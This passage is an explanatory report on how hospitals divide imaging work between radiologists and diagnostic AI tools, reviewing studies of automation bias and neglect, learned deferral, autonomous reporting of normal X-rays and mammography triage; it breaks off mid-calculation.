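When radiologists search for similar cases, they choose which scans to get help with. If a tool runs on every scan, the hospital has to decide in advance how to divide the reading between the tool and the radiologist. It can have a radiologist read every case with the tool's output in view. It can let the tool report some cases alone, usually those it scores as almost certainly normal. Or it can send each case to whichever is more likely to read it correctly, which requires data on the kinds of cases each gets wrong.

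In a large experiment with chest X-rays, giving radiologists the tool's output did not improve their diagnoses on average. This weakens the case for having a radiologist read everything with the tool, which looks like the safest choice because the radiologist gains information and loses none.

### The experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists past cases from 324 Stanford patients. They recruited most of the radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the case, they also saw the tool's output, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability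 that it was present and said whether they would treat it or follow it up.

The tool was a neural network trained on the CheXpert collection. It estimated the probability of each finding from the image alone. Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai in New York set the reference standard by reading every case with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

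The researchers used three designs, because each has a different weakness:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the tool and then read them again with it.

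The tool's AUC was 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the tool's output with the radiologist's own estimate reached 0.88, but radiologists who saw the output did not become more accurate. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the tool's, but no closer to the experts' answer. Without the tool or the clinical history, their estimates were on average 0.226 away from that answer, which was either 0 or 1. The tool's output increased the distance by 0.003, which is well within chance. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%, which was statistically significant. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the tool.

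Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the tool's output when the tool was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. They also did better when they had been unsure on their own, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was there.

The tool's measured performance depends on whose readings are used as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five experts with the other participants who had seen the history, the tool beat only 43% of the radiologists. The main result was more robust. Across six alternative analyses, the effect of showing the output ranged from 0.006 closer to the standard to 0.019 further away, so the tool did not help much in any of them.

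The benefit of reading the patient's history is less certain. The five experts had read the history, so participants who also read it were more likely to agree with them. The benefit disappeared when the standard was based on participants who had seen only the X-ray. A standard set with more information is probably closer to the truth, but it's unclear from the experiment how much of the gain came from better diagnosis and how much from having the same information as the experts. The comparison may also favor the tool, because its training images and the test patients both came from Stanford.

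### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To explain why the radiologists didn't benefit, Agarwal and colleagues compared their estimates with those of someone who combines evidence perfectly. The comparison uses odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that evidence occurs in patients with the disease as in patients without it.

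The researchers describe a radiologist who has seen the tool's output with this equation:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the tool's output) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The weights b and d show how much the radiologist relies on the tool and on their own reading, respectively. For someone who combines the evidence perfectly, both are 1. A radiologist shows automation bias if b is larger than d, and automation neglect, which means giving the tool too little weight relative to their own reading, if b is smaller. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so these radiologists showed strong automation neglect. An output that should have multiplied the odds by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4.

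The other mistake was to treat the tool's output as independent evidence. The tool and the radiologist look at the same image, so they often react to the same feature. Suppose that 20% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, and the tool's output, taken alone, would also multiply them by 4. If the two are independent, the odds become 1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4, a probability of 80%. If the tool was reacting only to the shadow that the radiologist has already counted, its output adds nothing, and the odds are 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%.

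With the estimated weights, a radiologist in this example would raise their estimate from 50% to about 59%. That is too low if the tool found something new and too high if it found the same shadow. Automation neglect reduces the error from counting the same shadow twice, but it also loses most of the value of new evidence.

Automation neglect alone can't explain why some output made the radiologists worse. Radiologists who only underweight the tool adjust their estimates in the right direction, but too little, so whenever the output changes their decision, a perfect reasoner would have made the same change. But a radiologist who ignores the overlap between the tool's information and their own can adjust in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, the radiologist sees a clear shadow and estimates 50%, and the tool gives 30%. The tool has processed the same shadow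 and would normally give such an image a higher score, so its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. A radiologist who treats the tool as a separate test raises the estimate instead, because 30% is higher than the 15% rate among all patients.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the tool's output moved estimates 0.042 further from the experts' answer. In another 25.1% of readings, where the model predicted a benefit, the output moved estimates 0.095 closer.

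The model fits these patterns well, but the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. They also leave open whether radiologists reason badly or misunderstand how the tool works. The difference matters because a hospital might be able to correct a misunderstanding with training. All the participants had seen 50 practice cases with the tool's output, which was evidently not enough training.

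### What the experiment implies for dividing cases

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether the tool alone, the radiologist alone or the radiologist with the tool should decide each case, given only the tool's output. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and counted a false positive as half as bad as a false negative, a ratio they inferred from the participants' recommendations.

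The results for airspace opacity depend on the cost of a missed finding. If that cost is below about $100, the tool should decide almost all cases alone, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it prevents. Missing a pneumonia or a tumour usually costs far more than that. When the cost is so high that the radiologist's time is negligible in comparison, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, in most of them without seeing the tool's output. Compared with radiologists reading every case alone, this division would reduce errors and save about $4.90 per patient.

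In practice, the tool would report X-rays that it scores as very likely clear. Radiologists do better on these cases with the tool's output than without it, but the tool alone does better still. Radiologists would read the uncertain cases without the output, because they do worse with it. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, the best plan would instead have the tool decide 21% of cases alone, even at a cost of $10,000 per missed finding, and have radiologists use its output in most of the others.

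The calculation considers one finding at a time. If the tool decides whether there is an airspace opacity but a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for other problems, such as broken ribs, the hospital saves little of the $10. Radiologists might also behave differently once a hospital divides the work, because knowing that the tool had not settled a case would give them a hint about the patient.

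The conclusion that radiologists should rarely see the output also comes from one tool and one kind of image. In Twilt and colleagues' prostate MRI study, radiologists did improve with the AI's help but still did worse than the AI alone, as one would expect if they gave its output too little weight.

### Who gains from the tool's help

A tool can help some radiologists even if its average effect is near zero. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of radiologists did better on average with the tool. A hospital that could identify these radiologists in advance might show the output only to them.

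Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for such radiologists in the data on all 227 participants. He used all 15 findings for which the tool gave a prediction and converted each probability to a yes or no. Accuracy was 90.09% without the tool and 90.61% with it. These figures are high partly because most of the 15 findings are absent in most patients.

Martin compared each radiologist's gain from the tool with their accuracy and calibration when working without it. Calibration here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from the tool. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. This makes sense because less accurate radiologists have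 more errors to correct, and those who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to defer to the tool.

The calibration finding is not robust. It was strongest among the 35 radiologists who used the tool on a second look at the same cases, where the tool's effect can't be separated from the effect of looking again. Among the 33 who read each case in separate sessions, it was much smaller and not statistically significant. It also lost significance under two other measures of calibration. An earlier analysis of 140 of these radiologists, which Martin cites, found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who would benefit. A hospital could measure both traits with a local reader study, but gains this small would be hard to confirm in a department with ten radiologists.

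### Software that decides who decides

In learned deferral, a program learns from past cases when to accept a tool's answer and when to pass the case to a radiologist.

The best-known example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) published with Google Research. For each past case, it needs the tool's score, the clinicians' opinion and the verified diagnosis, but not the image. It uses these to work out the scores at which the tool is right more often than the clinicians. On past mammograms from a UK screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed the same share of cancers and required 66% less work from clinicians.

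*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) presents a method for reducing the number of cases that a diagnostic program passes to an expert. The program refers patients when its diagnosis is uncertain. For fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, it referred 36% of patients, while an earlier method referred 69% to reach the same F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

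Dividing cases can work when the tool and radiologists have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for grading liver scarring on CT. The network was better than radiologists at recognising early scarring but worse at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Dividing the patients between them cut the number of radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

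All this software depends on the tool's score meaning the same thing in new patients as in earlier ones. Schurz and colleagues' Swedish study showed that the score's meaning can change when the mammography machines change. A hospital would need to repeat the training after changing its scanners, its tool or possibly its radiologists. Deferral also can't catch an error that the tool makes with high confidence, because the program sends the radiologist only the cases with scores at which the tool has tended to be wrong.

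### Giving each a separate job

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the 227-radiologist experiment, and the physician Eric Topol drew a broader conclusion in a 2025 editorial. According to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), they argue that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves, and that hospitals should therefore give each a clearly separate role. They propose three arrangements:

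- In the AI-first arrangement, software gathers the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the image.
- In the doctor-first arrangement, the radiologist makes the diagnosis, and software drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- In case allocation, AI handles routine cases alone, and radiologists take the ambiguous and critical ones.

The AI-first and doctor-first arrangements avoid the problem of overlapping evidence because the software and the radiologist no longer interpret the same image. They also give the radiologist more clinical history, which was the only thing that helped in the experiment. Of the three arrangements, only case allocation uses a diagnostic tool's ability to find disease in an image, and it carries the risks of letting software report alone.

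A hospital could switch between arrangements. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a trauma centre might have AI review X-rays overnight and let radiologists lead during daytime teaching. They call for pilot programmes to measure accuracy and efficiency, and for a certification process for AI systems similar to the one for doctors. Rajpurkar thinks current systems are not ready, and expects the discussion to change once they can handle the same range of tasks as a senior resident.

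### Reasons to have a radiologist read everything

A radiologist has information about the patient that the tool lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity that could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if not. Developers could reduce this advantage by training tools on such information too, but they would have to collect it and remove everything that identifies the patient, which is much harder for written notes than for images.

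Rare findings are a more lasting reason for radiologist review. A tool trained on 14 categories can give a wrong result with high confidence when a patient fits none of them. For example, all three of Sanayei and colleagues' networks classified the X-ray of a right-sided heart as normal. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a radiologist would not have sent this one. Such errors barely affect a tool's average accuracy because so few patients have each rare condition.

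A radiologist who signs a report can explain the decision, speak to the referring doctor and accept responsibility for a mistake. If no physician has looked at the image, the hospital has to decide who will take on these duties, within legal limits that differ between countries. In *Balancing human and AI roles in clinical imaging*, a comment on CoDoC, Gilbert (2023) suggests that combining AI with human expertise could give the best accuracy while keeping a safety net. Gilbert declared consultancy work for Google's parent company.

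These reasons depend on the radiologist reading carefully, which is hard to sustain when almost every image is normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reports that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show an abnormality, and warns that long runs of normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss an abnormal one. If a tool removed some of the normal images, radiologists could spend more time on the rest. The added risk would depend on how many abnormal images the tool also removed.

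### Tools that report without a radiologist

ChestLink, a tool from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes reports for chest X-rays it classifies as "high-confidence normal" without involving a radiologist. It leaves the rest to radiologists, including most normal X-rays, because the company has chosen a very cautious threshold.

A Danish study tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients. Two chest radiologists set the reference standard without seeing the tool's results, and a third settled their disagreements. The tool identified 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, nearly 27 points more than the original radiology reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Part of that gap is probably due to radiologists leaving minor findings out of their reports. The tool cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or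 28%, according to AuntMinnie. Those 120 made up 7.8% of all the examinations.

At 99.1% sensitivity, the tool also cleared about 10 abnormal X-rays. About 10 of its 130 "normal" reports would therefore have been wrong, or nearly 8%. This looks alarming, but 72% of the patients in the study had an abnormality. The same error rates give a very different result where abnormalities are less common:

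| Abnormal X-rays per 10,000 | Normal X-rays the tool clears | Abnormal X-rays it clears by mistake | Share of its reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 (as in the Danish study) | 784 | 65 | 7.6% |
| 2,000 | 2,240 | 18 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 2,772 | 1 | 0.03% |

The tool is therefore safer and more useful in routine screening than in a hospital, where more patients are sick. The table uses the same sensitivity for both settings, although abnormalities may be subtler in outpatients than in hospital patients.

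A larger UK evaluation compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 existing reports. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, the tool classified 9,821 X-rays as normal, equal to 26.5% of those that clinicians had called normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these 9,821 X-rays (4.3%), but the researchers considered only 15 clinically significant (0.15%, or about one in 650). Because the existing reports were the standard, the researchers could not count abnormalities that both the tool and the clinician had missed.

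A hospital can clear more X-rays if it accepts more misses. In a 2024 study of 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals, described in an RSNA press release, researchers estimated how many unremarkable X-rays a commercial tool could safely rule out. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* gives a range of 24.5% to 52.7%. In the RSNA release, lead researcher Louis Plesner says earlier work had shown that AI could issue normal reports with no human involved. All these studies used past X-rays, so no patient was sent home because of the tool's report. In the UK, Nash, Vaz and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether hospitals can do without human review (*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, 2026).

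For tuberculosis screening, the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of a human reader since 2021 for people aged 15 and over. Many of the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists, so without software there is often no reading at all. People the software flags get a laboratory test, usually of sputum, which can catch a false alarm before treatment starts but can't catch a case the software missed. Where human readers are available, they can still improve the results. In the CoDoC study, passing some cases to clinicians cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial tuberculosis tools tested, without more missed disease.

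### The proposal for New York's public hospitals

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. At a panel discussion on 25 March 2026, he said that if regulators allowed it, "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* describes his plan for breast screening, in which AI would read every mammogram first and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal. Katz expected major savings and better access to screening.

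Another hospital chief on the panel, David Lubarsky of Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. How good that is depends on how many of these women have cancer. If 50 in 10,000 do, the tool finds about 94% of cancers, but if only 10 in 10,000 do, it finds about 70%. Radiology Business also quotes Lubarsky as calling the AI better than human beings, while Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) attributes a similar remark to Katz. Semafor adds that the number of US radiologists has grown since the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace them.

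Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that reading by AI alone would immediately cause harm and deaths, though the article gives no figures for this. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents physicians in Katz's own hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' judgment but not technology that replaces it. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful in a talk on 12 April. An opinion piece, AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, argues that replacement would move the risk to patients. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Katz has to control what his hospitals spend on radiologists and the radiologists' jobs depend on it.

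Katz's plan goes well beyond what the ChestLink studies tested. ChestLink clears only the X-rays it scores as most clearly normal, about a quarter of the normal ones. Under Katz's plan, the AI would clear every mammogram it didn't flag, including those just below the threshold. In the earlier screening example, no radiologist would read the mammograms of the eight people whose cancers the tool missed.

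A Norwegian study of 30,724 screening examinations comes closer to testing such a plan. The researchers used a commercial tool on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images of thin slices of the breast, and calculated what would have happened if radiologists had read only the examinations that the tool scored as high risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that this would have cut radiologists' reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The tool may also have given high scores to some women whose cancers the radiologists originally missed, but a calculation on past images can't show whether a radiologist would have acted on those scores. In a programme that now finds cancer in 1,000 women a year, 27 of them would get a normal result without a radiologist looking at their images.

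## Measuring automation bias

When a radiologist reads every scan with a tool's output in view, the hospital relies on the radiologist to notice when the tool is wrong. Automation bias weakens that protection because it leads the radiologist to repeat the tool's errors. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because an algorithm supplied it. A tool's accuracy figures don't show which of the two a department is prone to, so someone has to test radiologists on cases that the tool gets wrong.

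### Two different errors

A radiologist can report disease because the tool marked a harmless spot, and the patient may then have an unnecessary scan or biopsy. A radiologist can also overlook disease that the tool did not mark, leaving a cancer or clot untreated.

When the tool marks nothing, the reader may take this as a sign that the image is normal. *MDEF-AI*, a conceptual paper, calls this "AI Omission Trust" and argues that it grows as clinicians come to trust a tool's ability to find disease. Some of this trust is justified, since nearly all of a good screening tool's "normal" results are correct. It does harm when it makes a reader search less carefully or dismiss a faint shadow that would otherwise have led to a recall.

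The two errors need separate measurements, because a reader can be good at rejecting false alarms and bad at noticing missed cancers.

### How to measure them

The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Collect cases in which the verified diagnosis shows that the tool was wrong, in both directions, and mix them with cases in which it was right.
2. Have the same radiologists read all the cases with and without the tool's output.
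3. For each kind of tool error, count the diagnoses that went from right to wrong.

Counting how often readers agree with wrong AI predictions can badly overstate automation bias if their unaided diagnoses aren't also recorded. In the randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), readers made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, and the reader's diagnosis matched it in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the unaided diagnosis had also been wrong, so only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong.

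The 12 correct diagnoses that wrong predictions overturned are 0.2% of all the assisted diagnoses, which is a fair measure of the total harm from this tool. But they are at least 31% of the correct diagnoses that a wrong prediction could have overturned. There were at most 39 of these: the 12 that changed and the 27 in which the final diagnosis did not match the AI's. The 0.2% is low mainly because the AI was rarely wrong, and it would rise if the AI got worse.

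People also change their minds without help, so a careful experiment includes a second reading without the tool. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) had no such control. Ten residents rated how suspicious 223 breasts looked, then rated them again four weeks later with the AI's output and their own earlier ratings in view. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings, or 9.7%, but it is unclear how many they would have changed without the AI. Residents who changed a rating also had to say whether the AI had shown them something they had overlooked or whether they had trusted it over their own judgement, and only the second answer suggests automation bias.

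Real errors by AI tools are hard to collect. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that one product, set at a high threshold, missed cancers in a pooled 0.12% of screening examinations. At that rate, a hospital would have to search about 12,000 examinations to find 14 missed cancers. Some researchers therefore make up incorrect AI outputs to measure automation bias.

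Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, measured automation bias with 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. They analysed the readings of five radiologists, who first read without AI and then in three more sessions with results they believed came from real programs. The researchers had made 12 of the results wrong. For the four cancers that the "AI" called normal, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% unaided to between 21% and 33% with the false result, depending on how the researchers presented it. For the eight healthy patients it called abnormal, the false alarm rate rose from 51% to between 81% and 86%.

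This experiment is one of the few to measure both errors against unaided reading of the same images. But each figure for missed cancers is based on only 20 readings. Radiologists also found those four cancers easily on their own, and a real tool might seldom miss cancers like these.

### Invented advice on mammograms

The best-known experiment also used invented advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they presented as an AI system. The system suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. BI-RADS is the standard scale for recording how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the category helps determine the patient's next steps. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

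| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups scored almost the same, so a department that checked only those cases would conclude that its beginners read as well as its senior staff.

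The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' scale for this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists overstates the harm from the wrong suggestions. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the accuracy of about 80% includes any benefit from the right suggestions. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 55% of those 12 right on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 35 points, not 60. A wrong category also does not always mean a missed cancer, since recording a harmless cyst as a normal breast is an error that hurts nobody.

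In the critical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) accepts the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level, but not as an estimate of how often this happens in routine screening. The advice was wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real tool's would be, and no patient depended on the answers. It's hard to say which way the high error rate biases the result, though readers who notice several errors should trust the system less, which would make the measured effect too small.

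The effect may not be specific to software, since Sánchez notes that wrong advice from a human expert seems to mislead physicians about as much. If so, the second radiologist in a double reading is exposed to the same bias when they see the first one's opinion, which is a good reason to keep the two readings independent.

### Cancers that a real tool missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used the genuine errors of a commercial mammography tool, Lunit, and compared them with unaided reading. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the tool, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Tissue samples or three years of follow-up had confirmed the diagnoses. The set contained:

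- 26 cancers that the tool marked
- 14 cancers that it missed
- 14 healthy women with a false alarm
- 6 healthy women without one

For the 14 cancers the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided (10 cancers found) to 39% with the tool (5 or 6). For the 14 women for whom the tool raised a false alarm, median specificity rose from 21% unaided (3 women correctly cleared) to 39% with the tool (5 or 6). The tool misled readers when it failed to flag a cancer, but they seemed, if anything, to do better when it raised a false alarm.

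The eye tracking offers a partial explanation. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.47 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second without the tool and 0.44 with it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort and that they saw changes in gaze only when the tool was wrong. But the difference is about one fixation over a 30-second reading, which seems too little to explain why readers using the tool missed nearly half of the cancers they had found unaided. In some cases they probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

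Hall (2025) reports that in an earlier eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, AI made readers look longer at the regions with lesions, and their AUC rose slightly. The two results are compatible because AI marks draw attention to the marked areas, which helps if the tumour is there but may not if it is elsewhere.

The fixed order of the two rounds is a weakness in Taib and colleagues' design. A general change in caution between rounds could explain the result, because recalling fewer women in the second round would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, and both changes occurred. A group that read twice without the tool would have shown whether this happened. The gaze data are evidence against this explanation, since a general change should also have appeared in the cases where the tool was right. Practice can't easily explain the result, because it should have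 raised sensitivity in the second round.

An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues describe, avoided the problem by using separate groups of readers. When detection software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it. That 25-point loss makes the 32 points in the newer study more believable, although ten readers and 14 cancers are too few for a precise estimate. Taib and colleagues' readers also had little experience with AI, and radiologists who use a tool every day might trust it more or less.

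### False alarms on brain scans

A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in a brain artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Harmless arterial loops and branches can look like one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested how nine radiologists respond when a commercial tool wrongly identifies such a loop as an aneurysm.

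The radiologists read 20 MR scans twice, at least four weeks apart. Each time they had the tool for half of the scans, so the order did not favour either condition. The tool's findings included at least one false one in ten scans and were all correct in the other ten. Before starting, the radiologists saw five examples in which the tool was right. The researchers told them to look at the tool's marks before the original images.

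Each radiologist rated every artery segment from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Each experience group had three radiologists, so it made 30 ratings of the ten false findings in each condition.

| Radiologists | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", unaided | With the false mark | Recommended a follow-up MRI, unaided | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 | 21 |
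| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 | 6 |

Only the residents' changes were statistically significant. The false marks led them to recommend 12 more MRI scans for patients with nothing wrong at the marked place. The residents also gained the most from the tool. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which could be due to chance. Among all nine radiologists, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%. A hospital that looked only at these overall figures would see a clear benefit and no sign of automation bias.

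Many of the residents' changes were small. A rating of 2 still means "likely not present", so a resident who moved from 1 to 2 had not made a wrong diagnosis but might still order a scan. Experiments should therefore record what readers would do next as well as their diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, found a similar gap between diagnosis and management. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents chose the correct BI-RADS category but changed the patient's management to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose a wrong category but the right management in only 4.3%.

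Fear of being sued may also explain some follow-up scans. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the tool had marked even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. They would be doing so to avoid a record of having overruled the tool, not because it had persuaded them, but their scans would look like automation bias in the data.

The experiment included no aneurysms that the tool missed. This gap is important because many of the readers assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might have overlooked. Two senior neuroradiologists set the reference standard by reading the same MR images, and a more definitive examination was available for only one patient.

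### Why false alarms misled some readers and not others

False marks made radiologists more suspicious in two of these experiments and less suspicious in another:

| Experiment | What readers saw | Suspicious readings, unaided | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | The word "abnormal", in one session with a box | 51% | 81% to 86% |
| Kim and colleagues, residents | An outlined spot | 37% | 77% |
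| Kim and colleagues, neuroradiologists | An outlined spot | 37% | 37% |
| Taib and colleagues | Marks with a score from 10 to 100 | 79% | 61% |

The percentages measure different things (a recommended CT scan, any rating above 1, and a recall), so only the direction of change is comparable.

Experience explains part of the difference. The neuroradiologists in Kim and colleagues' study ignored the false marks, and the readers in Taib and colleagues' study were also experienced. But three of the six radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study had at least six years' experience. In a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the most experienced readers showed automation bias in 30.0% of the manipulated cases, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced.

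The score next to the mark is probably more important. The label "Abnormal" doesn't indicate any uncertainty, whereas a score of 10 out of 100 looks more like reassurance than a warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* presents the case of a healthy woman from Taib and colleagues' study. The tool placed three marks on her images, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, but only two did with it.

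*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the same company's software and also displayed marks for scores of 10 or higher, but counted an examination as positive only at 40 or higher. By that rule, the tool correctly classified this woman as healthy, and the readers who changed their minds were following a correct result. If many of the 14 false alarms had similarly low scores, readers were accepting the tool's low estimate of risk more than resisting its errors.

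Readers may also discount marks from a tool that produces a lot of them. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists estimated the chance of cancer after learning a system's yes-or-no result and its false-alarm rate. They took the rate into account when the system reported cancer, but not when it reported none.

Finally, without the tool, Taib and colleagues' readers already raised false alarms on 79% of these women, which left little room for the tool to increase that rate. Experienced screening readers would recall far fewer healthy women in practice, so a convincing false mark could do more harm there than in the experiment.

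### What rare disease does to attention

In most of these experiments, half or more of the patients had the disease, while fewer than 1% of women who attend screening have breast cancer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) points out that people miss a large share of rare targets.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study suggests how much a high proportion of cancers in a test set can raise recall rates on mammograms. They took 758 examinations from Swedish screening, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy ones. When study radiologists read the same images in a set where half the women had cancer, they recalled 81% and 33%, respectively. Nobody had told them the proportion, but the researchers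 think they gradually noticed it and became quicker to recall. The comparison is imperfect because the study radiologists were different people and could not see earlier mammograms or the patient's history.

Because cancers are rare in ordinary screening, automation bias could do either less or more harm there than the experiments suggest. If screening readers find fewer of the difficult cancers unaided, they will overlook fewer extra cancers because of the tool's errors. But they also hardly ever learn that the tool has missed a cancer. Taib and colleagues' readers met a cancer the tool had missed in about one case in four, against roughly one in 800 in practice, so readers in practice have much less reason to keep looking. *The message matters* cites laboratory experiments in which people overlooked more cancers when software failed to mark them than when they had no software. None of these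 studies followed screening radiologists over months of ordinary work, so the net effect of rarity is unknown.

False alarms become a bigger problem when disease is rare. About 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm, and Kim and colleagues calculate that a tool with 83.5% specificity would falsely report one in 16.2% of people scanned. If residents ordered extra MRI scans for 40% of these false findings, as they did in the experiment, they would order about 65 unnecessary scans for every 1,000 people scanned.

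### When assistance finds fewer cancers

Whether automation bias outweighs the tool's help depends on how often the tool misses disease. Suppose that readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers the tool misses, as in Taib and colleagues' study, and gain 10 points on the cancers it marks. The 10 points are an assumption, so this calculation is an illustration and not a forecast. Assistance breaks even when the losses equal the gains:

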